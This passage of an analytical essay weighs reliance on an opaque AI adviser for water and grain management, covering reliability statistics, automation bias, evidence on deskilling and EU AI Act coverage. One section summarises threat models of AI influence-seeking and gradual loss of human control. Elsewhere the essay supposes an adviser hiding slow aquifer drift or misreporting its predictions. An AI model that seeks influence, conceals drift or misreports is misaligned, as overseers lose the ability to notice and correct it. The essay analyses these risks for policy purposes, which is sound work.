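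Defenders of opaque medical AI build an argument on such cases. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to justify a design by explaining it. Doctors often lack that kind of knowledge, and a plausible explanation can then do harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because more of the people taking the supplements got lung cancer and died. The defenders conclude that patients are safer when doctors test whether something works than when they insist on knowing why. A hospital that rejects the more accurate program because nobody can explain it will miss illnesses it could have caught.

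The northern cod could serve as another example, since scientists could read those models and the fishery still collapsed.

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a person is entitled to a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not she can explain the process. For example, someone who reads a thermometer knows the temperature even if she has no idea why the liquid rises.

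This is a good argument, and it would apply to the adviser if anyone could show that the adviser was reliable. In the medical version, doctors should use a program only for tasks on which somebody has tested it, compare it with current practice in trials, and check it again when conditions change. Drugs suit such trials because thousands of patients can take the same compound, and one patient's recovery rarely affects another's. The adviser is harder to test this way because it changes every Monday.

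### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from seeing how a model used the data, because this exposed errors and false assumptions that they could then correct. Their most accurate models were short and built from meaningful quantities.

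She also discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. But COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against buying secret models but weaker evidence about large neural networks.

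Rudin distrusts explanations added afterwards, which usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which cases those are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users understand a system and make doctors who work with it more accurate. Both could be right, since rough explanations may help doctors on average over a thousand patients and still mislead hydrologists about the one drought for which they needed them.

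Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to tables with meaningful columns, and she accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. The learned weather models that came later are a difficult case for this view, since they mostly beat ECMWF's physical model on ordinary weather. Their success suggests that a country that refused all opaque models would sometimes get worse forecasts, though it doesn't strictly test Rudin's claim, because a physical model is not a readable learned model of the kind she builds.

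Readability can be worth some loss of accuracy, as a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows. The network was more accurate than the readable alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. The prediction was correct as long as hospitals kept giving them that care. If doctors had used it to decide who could go home, they might have sent away the patients who most needed care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the asthma rule. Testing the network on past patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the extra care.

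Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making sellers report how accurate readable models are. The fifteen countries could apply this to part of the adviser's work, since reservoir levels and grain stocks come in the kind of tables she has in mind. If the adviser still did clearly better than the readable models, the countries would again have to judge it by its record.

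### Thirty clean years

Suppose the adviser makes one major decision a year about how much water to hold back for the dry season, and gets through thirty years without a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of n clean years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean decisions in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
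|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that has run for thirty years without a disaster could still have almost a one-in-ten chance of causing one each year. Showing that the annual chance is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the bound usually means that software with a higher failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. Software only somewhat better than the bound would pass quite often. A system that fails one year in fifty has a 55% chance of running for thirty years without a failure.

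Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, look ahead instead. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, they calculate

chance of t more clean years = (years already clean) / (years already clean + t)

After thirty years without a failure, the adviser would have an even chance of lasting another thirty and a 23% chance of lasting another century. Littlewood and Strigini admit that people can quibble about how to represent having no prior opinion, but they point out that this cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability a critical system needs and what anyone can observe.

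A supplier's reputation adds only limited assurance. If all five of a company's earlier systems met their targets, a similar calculation gives the sixth a chance of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, of meeting its own. This also assumes that the sixth system is similar to the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

### A million years of testing

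Engineers faced this problem with aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical equipment to occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in thirty years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure in testing. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

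Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers must run the program for another long period before they can trust the repair.

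A ministry can tolerate more than one failure in a billion hours. But a system that makes one major decision a year cannot build a long enough record to show even that it fails less than once in a thousand decisions.

### Dry years come together

The 9.5% bound is also too optimistic, because it treats the thirty years as thirty separate tests. Droughts often last several years, and if the adviser misjudges an aquifer this year, it will probably misjudge it next year too. Salako and Zhao use a model with a second number, λ, for the chance that one failure follows another. The chance of n clean years is then

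(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

For thirty clean years, this formula gives the following bounds:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Same as in any other year | 9.5% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 95% |

In the last row, every year has the same outcome as the first, so thirty years provide no more evidence than one. Nobody knows the right value for the adviser. Salako and Zhao let assessors account for their doubts about independence without choosing a single value, because ignoring those doubts can make the conclusions "extremely optimistic".

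Counting all fifteen countries would give 450 yearly decisions and a bound of 0.7% if the decisions were independent, but the countries all rely on one network, and some of them share a monsoon. Even programs written by different people tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

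The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. If severe droughts come about once in fifteen years, the adviser has probably faced two. With no failures in those two, the upper bound on its failure rate in severe droughts is still 78%, and the other 28 years of its record do little to lower that. The droughts of the next thirty years may also be worse. Butler and Finelli note that testing takes even longer when the failure rate changes over time, because engineers must then estimate it separately for each period.

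The adviser is also updated every week, so the version that makes this year's decision has never made one before and, strictly speaking, has no record. A defender could reply that the record belongs to the whole process of learning and updating, which has produced more than 1,500 sound versions. This is reasonable as long as the next update resembles the earlier ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions methods for carrying confidence from an old version of a self-driving car to a new one. Some of these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which the ministry would still need to establish.

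The ministry's log might also be too crude. Salako and Muhammad studied records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use such records cautiously. A log with thirty years of "no disaster" entries has even less detail, so the ministry could not use it to tell good advice from bad advice that was followed by lucky rain.

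### Why weather forecasts are easier to judge

ECMWF made roughly 2,000 test forecasts with its learned weather model before putting it into service. Each covered the whole globe and could be checked against the actual weather within days. Because weather is similar from one day to the next, the forecasts amount to fewer than 2,000 independent tests, but still many.

The centre also learns something about a model's quality every ordinary day, without waiting for a disaster, because it can measure whether a forecast was wrong by half a degree or by five. Issuing a forecast does not change the weather, so forecasters can score several models on the same day. Each version of a model stays fixed for months, so its scores describe the model that forecasters are using. Even with these advantages, good average scores concealed the learned models' weakness on record-breaking extremes.

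A thirty-year plan for an aquifer has none of these advantages. Ten successful plans would take three centuries and still leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Accurate weekly river forecasts in the meantime would be only indirect evidence that the plan is wise.

### Simulations, old cases and small trials

Simulation seems the obvious way to get more decisions. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system responds to one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. At that speed, engineers could run 3,000 of the adviser's yearly decisions in five minutes.

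However, somebody has to judge whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but add that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the standard for judging answers can be trusted. The adviser's tests depend on a simulated Earth for both, so the adviser could pass a million of them by relying on the simulation's mistakes. Simulation is more useful for rejecting a system, since a ministry should not trust an adviser that cannot manage even a simplified river.

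Engineers could also test the system on past droughts, provided they had kept those years out of the training data. This works well for forecasts, because the weather that followed is on record, but decisions are harder to test. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car brakes and no crash follows, this does not show that it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, and sometimes how other drivers would have reacted. To test different advice on a past drought, the ministry would need to model what farmers would have planted and what grain traders would have charged. The number of past droughts also limits how many such tests are possible.

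The best of these replies is to run small, reversible trials. The countries could pick 200 small reservoirs and let the adviser set the releases at a randomly chosen half of them, within 5% of the hydrologists' figure. This would test the adviser on real water, its mistakes would do little damage, and nobody would need to explain its decisions. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which safe driving at each stage justifies a little more exposure at the next. Across 100 reservoirs, the adviser would make 3,000 yearly decisions in thirty years, though a drought that hit all the reservoirs at once would provide much less evidence than 100 independent tests.

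Such trials could justify wider use of the adviser for small decisions, but they would provide much less evidence about large ones. One district that plants more wheat has no effect on the world price, while fifteen countries doing the same might cause a glut. And no one can run a reversible trial of emptying a province's only aquifer.

### How much inspection has to add

Suppose the ministry wants to be 95% sure that the adviser's yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand, and that the only other possibility is a worse system with a higher rate. Bayes' rule gives the confidence it would need before counting the thirty clean years:

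| How often the worse system would fail | Confidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | 45% |
| 1 year in 20 | 81% |
| 1 year in 50 | 91% |
| 1 year in 100 | 94% |

The record is strong evidence that the system isn't terrible, but it does little to rule out a mediocre one. If the ministry wants to be 95% confident that the system is not one that fails once in fifty years, it must already be 91% confident for other reasons, because thirty clean years add only four points. These figures assume that the years are independent and the system never changes, so the record would add even less for the adviser. In Littlewood and Strigini's more extreme example, an assessor who wants to show a median of a million hours before failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours from the start.

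Inspecting very simple software can give people reason to believe it has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system simple enough that it could be fault-free. If assessors allow for that possibility, more clean tests never reduce their confidence. Otherwise they eventually can, because strongly linked test outcomes would also produce a very long clean run. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that the further ahead assessors look, the closer their guaranteed confidence in failure-free running falls to the probability that the software has no faults. That probability is effectively zero for the adviser, because its forecasts are always a little wrong.

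Inspecting the adviser would only need to show that its advice depends on relationships that should still hold in a drought worse than any on record, and that Sunday's update left those relationships intact. The tools researchers have used on GraphCast cannot yet show this for even one complete weather forecast.

A recommendation may be easier to check than the system behind it. If the system recommends draining a third of a reservoir, hydrologists can calculate whether the rest would supply the city even if no rain fell until autumn. If it would, the city will have enough water until then whether or not the system is reliable. Hydrologists could not check a thirty-year plan this way if its effects depended on crops, prices and a changing climate.

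The ministry could also reduce the reliability it needs from the adviser. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that bars anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Plants that need more protection must get it from separate safeguards. If the fifteen countries kept enough grain to survive a lost harvest and enough hydrologists to run the dams without the adviser, they could learn from its failures as doctors learn from a failed drug.

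## How could dependence turn an error into a catastrophe?

A ministry can refuse a learning system's recommendation only if it has another way to run its dams. It can in the first year, because the hydrologists who used to run them still work there. If the ministry loses those hydrologists, the same mistake by the system can do far more damage, because people are less likely to notice it, slower to stop it and less able to cope afterwards.

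### The operator's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, describes how automation changes the job of the person who checks it. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the operators no longer practise. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

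An operator who takes over from an automated system also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A hydrologist who took back control of a river after ten years might need a whole season to do the same.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because its judgment was better than the operator's, she has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because she has no good basis for rejecting its decisions.

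The people who watched over the early automated plants had once run them by hand, an advantage that would not last. The ministry's hydrologists who had managed a drought themselves would eventually retire, and their successors would only have watched the adviser manage one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training because people so rarely have to step in, though a finance minister would probably find this hard to accept.

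### Experiments on accepting advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested a related effect on 3,132 people in five experiments (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Each person was asked six hard questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so people who followed its advice usually made a mistake.

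In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the time, compared with 2% for people who could ask for AI advice. When the researchers paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, the figures were 41% and 8%. The effect was about as large in another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically. When the researchers also measured confidence, with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

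Film trivia is very different from dam management, and the researchers picked questions the AI would fail, so these figures do not show how often advice misleads people in practice. But the result matters for the ministry because a hydrologist who says "I don't know whether this release is safe" gives officials a reason to wait or to measure something. Calculating a rival figure for a reservoir also takes a great deal of work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

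Specialists seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When specialists did their usual kind of work, the evidence was much weaker or absent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a similar result from 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think training may explain this but say they cannot prove it.

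Trained hydrologists might therefore resist bad advice quite well at first. But Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After ten years of good advice, the adviser would be the kind of system that people check least carefully.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

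### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken professional skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

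| Examination | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the tool, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

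Doctors using the tool found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared only the last two rows would still conclude that the tool helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had already come to rely on it.

The study has serious weaknesses. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it, and the patients seen before and after the introduction of AI differed somewhat. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says the heavier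 workload might explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task may shift their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish team agrees that its work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

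A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, and the remaining gain was not significant. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, though they studied only six.

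The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. If so, hospital doctors could recover quickly because they see new patients every day. But the ministry's hydrologists would have only one dry season a year to practise on, and the first might be the drought in which the adviser failed.

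### Advice that gets harder to refuse

A ministry that wants to lose as little of the harvest as possible should refuse the adviser when

expected loss from following it > expected loss from managing without it

Dependence increases the loss from managing without the adviser. Suppose that in the first year the ministry would lose 4% of the harvest to bad water decisions if it relied on its own staff, and 2% if it followed the adviser. Ten years later most of the staff have gone, and the ministry alone would lose 15%. Even if the adviser became five times worse and lost 10% of the harvest, the ministry would still be right to follow it that year. But people would be worse off than if they had never had the adviser.

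Individual officials would have further reasons to give in. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 recommendations are seriously wrong. A good hydrologist recognises 4 of them, but she also objects to 5% of the sound recommendations, which is about 50, so only about one in thirteen of her objections is right. Listening to her is still worthwhile if one disastrous release does more harm than a dozen needless refusals, as it easily could. But her colleagues will mostly remember the needless refusals. Allan Tucker of Brunel University London, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that an expert who might have to defend overruling an AI may find it safer to agree.

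The ministry would also have to decide every year whether to keep paying for its alternatives: a second river model, a network of gauges and a team that practises running the dams by hand. In a good year, these appear to achieve nothing. Cutting them would save money that year, but the resulting harm may not appear for decades.

Weather services show little sign of this so far. ECMWF and NOAA still run physical models beside their learned ones, which depend on physical models for training data and starting conditions. A service that abandoned physical modelling and observation would therefore damage its learned forecasts too, unless somebody else did the work. Smaller services might well let others do it. If twenty of them dropped their own models and downloaded ECMWF's, each would save money and might get better forecasts, but forecasters would have fewer independent forecasts to check a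 strange one against.

Observing networks can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2025, the US National Weather Service suspended balloon launches at several stations because of staff shortages. An agency might find it harder to argue for restoring such launches if its AI forecasts still scored well on average, even if the missing measurements mattered most in extreme weather.

The evidence that infrastructure could lose its alternatives to AI is mostly expert judgment. Pendleton and colleagues warn that reversing course could become prohibitively expensive once utilities have built AI into their operations. They cite the precedent of cloud computing, where many organisations came to depend on a few companies and several large outages have since shown the risk. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also worry that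 harm could spread across sectors because a few models and datasets dominate AI. They list the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge as another possible effect. A country could need that knowledge as part of its fallback, since a farmer who remembers which fields survived the last great drought can help when an AI adviser cannot. But Schön and colleagues rely on a literature review and six interviews, and they say these risks are hard to quantify.

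### Three routes to catastrophe

It takes the least dependence to turn an error into a catastrophe when the decision is irreversible. During a drought, for example, the adviser might recommend pumping a coastal aquifer so hard that seawater flows in, and the wells would stay salty for decades. This would take only one wrong recommendation that nobody could convincingly challenge before the pumps started. Ministries have ruined aquifers without an adviser too, but a shared adviser could give fifteen ministries in the same drought the same bad advice in the same week.

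In a slow drift, each error is too small to notice. Suppose an aquifer holds 200 units of water and gains 10 a year from rain. The adviser starts by allowing farms to pump 10, but every year it slightly overestimates the refill and allows 2% more. After thirty years, the farms are pumping 18 units a year and more than half of the stored water is gone. To stop the decline, they would have to cut their pumping by about 45%, after a generation of farmers had bought land and planted orchards expecting to have the water.

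Independent measurements of the water level would expose this drift early. Without them, the adviser could hide it by keeping the water supply steady. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controls can compensate for a developing fault, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. The adviser might draw more from a second aquifer as the first one emptied, so that every town's taps ran normally until both aquifers were low.

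Suddenly losing the adviser can cause harm even if its advice was always right. A cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier, a dispute between governments or a faulty update could take it out of service, leaving fifteen countries to manage without it at the same time. The harm depends on what they gave up while it worked. For example, they might have cut their grain reserves from 90 days of consumption to 30 because its warnings had always come in time to buy more. That would be a sensible saving while the adviser worked, but if it failed during a bad harvest, all fifteen countries could try to buy grain at once.

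Some interventions are also dangerous to interrupt. If countries cooled the planet for decades by reflecting sunlight while greenhouse gases kept building up, and then stopped abruptly, much of the warming they had prevented would occur within a decade or two. Strnad's simulated fossil-fuel economy had the same weakness, since it stayed within its limits only while the program kept intervening.

A slow drift and a sudden failure can also combine. The drift uses up the water that people would need while they learned to manage again, so a failure that would have been bearable in year 5 could be disastrous in year 30.

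### Losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the later work on the diamond vault, described two similar paths for society as a whole in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual safety, so it may reduce reports without reducing crime. As institutions pursue such measures more effectively, the measures drift from what people wanted, and people gradually lose the ability to change direction. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. An AI adviser that keeps the taps running while the aquifers empty would be a small example.

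On the other path, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helps them score well. They behave well as long as that is useful to them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, which makes others fail, and society depends on them too heavily to recover. The adviser could contribute to such a collapse without seeking influence, if dams, grain purchases and power stations relied on one another's automated decisions.

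In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano was describing an agency problem, in which someone hires an agent who knows more and has different interests. People usually benefit from hiring lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do, and Hanson saw nothing in the economic research on agency problems to suggest that more capable agents leave their employers catastrophically worse off. This is a fair challenge to any claim that an adviser's superior ability alone leads to disaster. But people can compare lawyers, sue them and replace them, while a dependent ministry may have no second adviser to compare with the first.

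Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI gradually replaces human labour and judgment, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, and people will have less power to make them respond. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them.

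Dependence on the adviser could weaken the people who might demand a change. Farmers can now put pressure on a water ministry partly because it needs their harvest reports and cooperation. If satellites supplied the reports and automatic gates controlled the water, the ministry could ignore the farmers more easily.

A common reply to Kulveit's group is that if AI systems do what their users want, people can use them to notice the loss of influence and resist it. Citizens could ask their own AI advisers which policies would leave them powerless. Voters and courts would also keep their legal powers, and governments have often protected people who contribute little to the economy, such as pensioners. This reply is persuasive if the systems are trustworthy and available to ordinary people, but less so if an adviser might misreport what its own model predicts. Christiano's essay and the paper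 by Kulveit's group both rely on incentives and historical comparisons, so they don't show how likely such an outcome is.

### What might limit the damage

Rivers, soils and fish stocks often change slowly, which gives people time to recover from a mistake. How much this helps depends on whether

time to notice + time to rebuild the missing skills < time the reserves last

If a country notices an error within a year and needs five years to train enough hydrologists, it will probably cope if it has ten years of groundwater, but it will not cope if it has three months of grain and no groundwater. Slow change gives a country more time to respond, but it also makes errors take longer to notice. Noticing is not always enough, either. The northern cod declined over years while scientists surveyed them, and Canada still closed the fishery too late.

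Stocks and trade can also absorb a great many errors. When one country misjudges its harvest, it can buy from others. Suppose fifteen countries of equal size each have a typical error of 10% in their harvest forecasts. The typical error for the whole group is then

10% × √(1/15 + (14/15) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the countries' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the group's error is only 2.6%. If ρ is one half, it is 7.3%, and if all the countries make the same error, it is the full 10%. Trade therefore protects countries well against separate mistakes and poorly against a shared one. Even then, countries outside the group could still sell them grain, which would make a worldwide famine much less likely than a simple story about one faulty adviser suggests.

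Those outsiders are likely to exist, because rival states will not all share an adviser. Two countries that quarrel over a river would be unlikely to let one system divide its water. Their use of separate systems is probably the best reason to doubt that a single error would reach the whole planet. But those systems could still make the same errors if they learned from the same data, since learned weather models from competing organisations already tend to go wrong on the same events. Rivalry can also deepen dependence, because a government that fears falling behind may be reluctant to slow its own adviser down. And in a shortage, a rival with spare grain might refuse to sell it.

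Refusing good advice also leads to deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. In another trial, on written medical cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access did not make full use of its advice. Sánchez also finds that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs. A country that rejected an AI adviser because of a speculative catastrophe could lose people to ordinary droughts every year.

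Suppose the adviser prevents 10,000 deaths a year, but its failure would kill 10 million people in countries that can no longer manage without it. Counting only expected deaths, it does more good than harm if its yearly chance of failure is below one in a thousand. Thirty years without a failure are far too few to show that. If the countries had stored enough grain and kept enough hydrologists to limit the deaths to 100,000, the adviser's yearly chance of failure would only have to be below one in ten. Thirty years without a failure would be just enough to show that, provided the years were independent and the adviser had stayed the same.

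## Which rules and designs would keep such decisions correctable?

The European Union has the most detailed law on AI in critical infrastructure, but it may not cover a system that only advises on how to divide scarce water. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for systems it treats as high-risk. Annex III of the Act includes in this group any system that its provider intends as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

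These stricter rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The amendment also clarified a grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original Act, most of these systems are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. The adviser updates every Sunday without anyone redesigning it, so lawyers could dispute whether a year of updates amounts to a significant design change.

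### What the high-risk rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules are sensible, but a ministry could probably satisfy them with a few trained officials and a stop button. They do not require it to keep hydrologists who can calculate for themselves how much water to release.

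Stopping such a system may also require cancelling the instructions it has already sent. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes this point in its title. If officials stopped the adviser on Wednesday, a dam might still open its gates on a schedule the adviser had sent on Monday, and a grain order might still go through.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. This is the right problem to address, but the article does not say how to judge whether they have succeeded. The adviser's own data could not show what farmers would have planted without its advice.

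Under Article 43, a provider must check a high-risk system against the rules before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified during the first check do not count as substantial, so the provider can make them every week without a new check. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the check without an outside body.

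The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure. A farmer who lost his water on the adviser's recommendation could not use this right to demand an explanation, even if the adviser were high-risk.

### Would the adviser count?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by what its provider intends it to do, so having a person approve the output does not take it out of the high-risk category. This part of the draft suits the threat model well because a ministry can keep approving a system's outputs long after it has stopped making the decisions itself.

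But the adviser would probably fall outside the rules anyway, because it would not be a safety component. Under the draft, an infrastructure system counts as one only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous fault or triggering a safe stop. Systems that only inform people or make operations more efficient do not qualify. A recommendation to drain a third of a reservoir affects who gets water but not the dam's physical integrity.

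In the examples given in the draft and in the European Commission's online guide, *Critical Infrastructure*, a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, but one that forecasts imbalances on a power grid is not. This is odd, since the Commission accepts that a malfunction in the second program could affect the grid's stability. It doesn't classify that program as high-risk because it sees no direct link between the program and the harm. The adviser's errors would likewise hurt people only indirectly, through the actions of ministers and farmers.

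The system's user must also be an organisation that its government has formally identified as critical. Water supply means drinking water and waste water, so a reservoir used only for irrigation appears to fall outside the category. Food is not among the listed infrastructure, which leaves out grain reserves and planting. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the category a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

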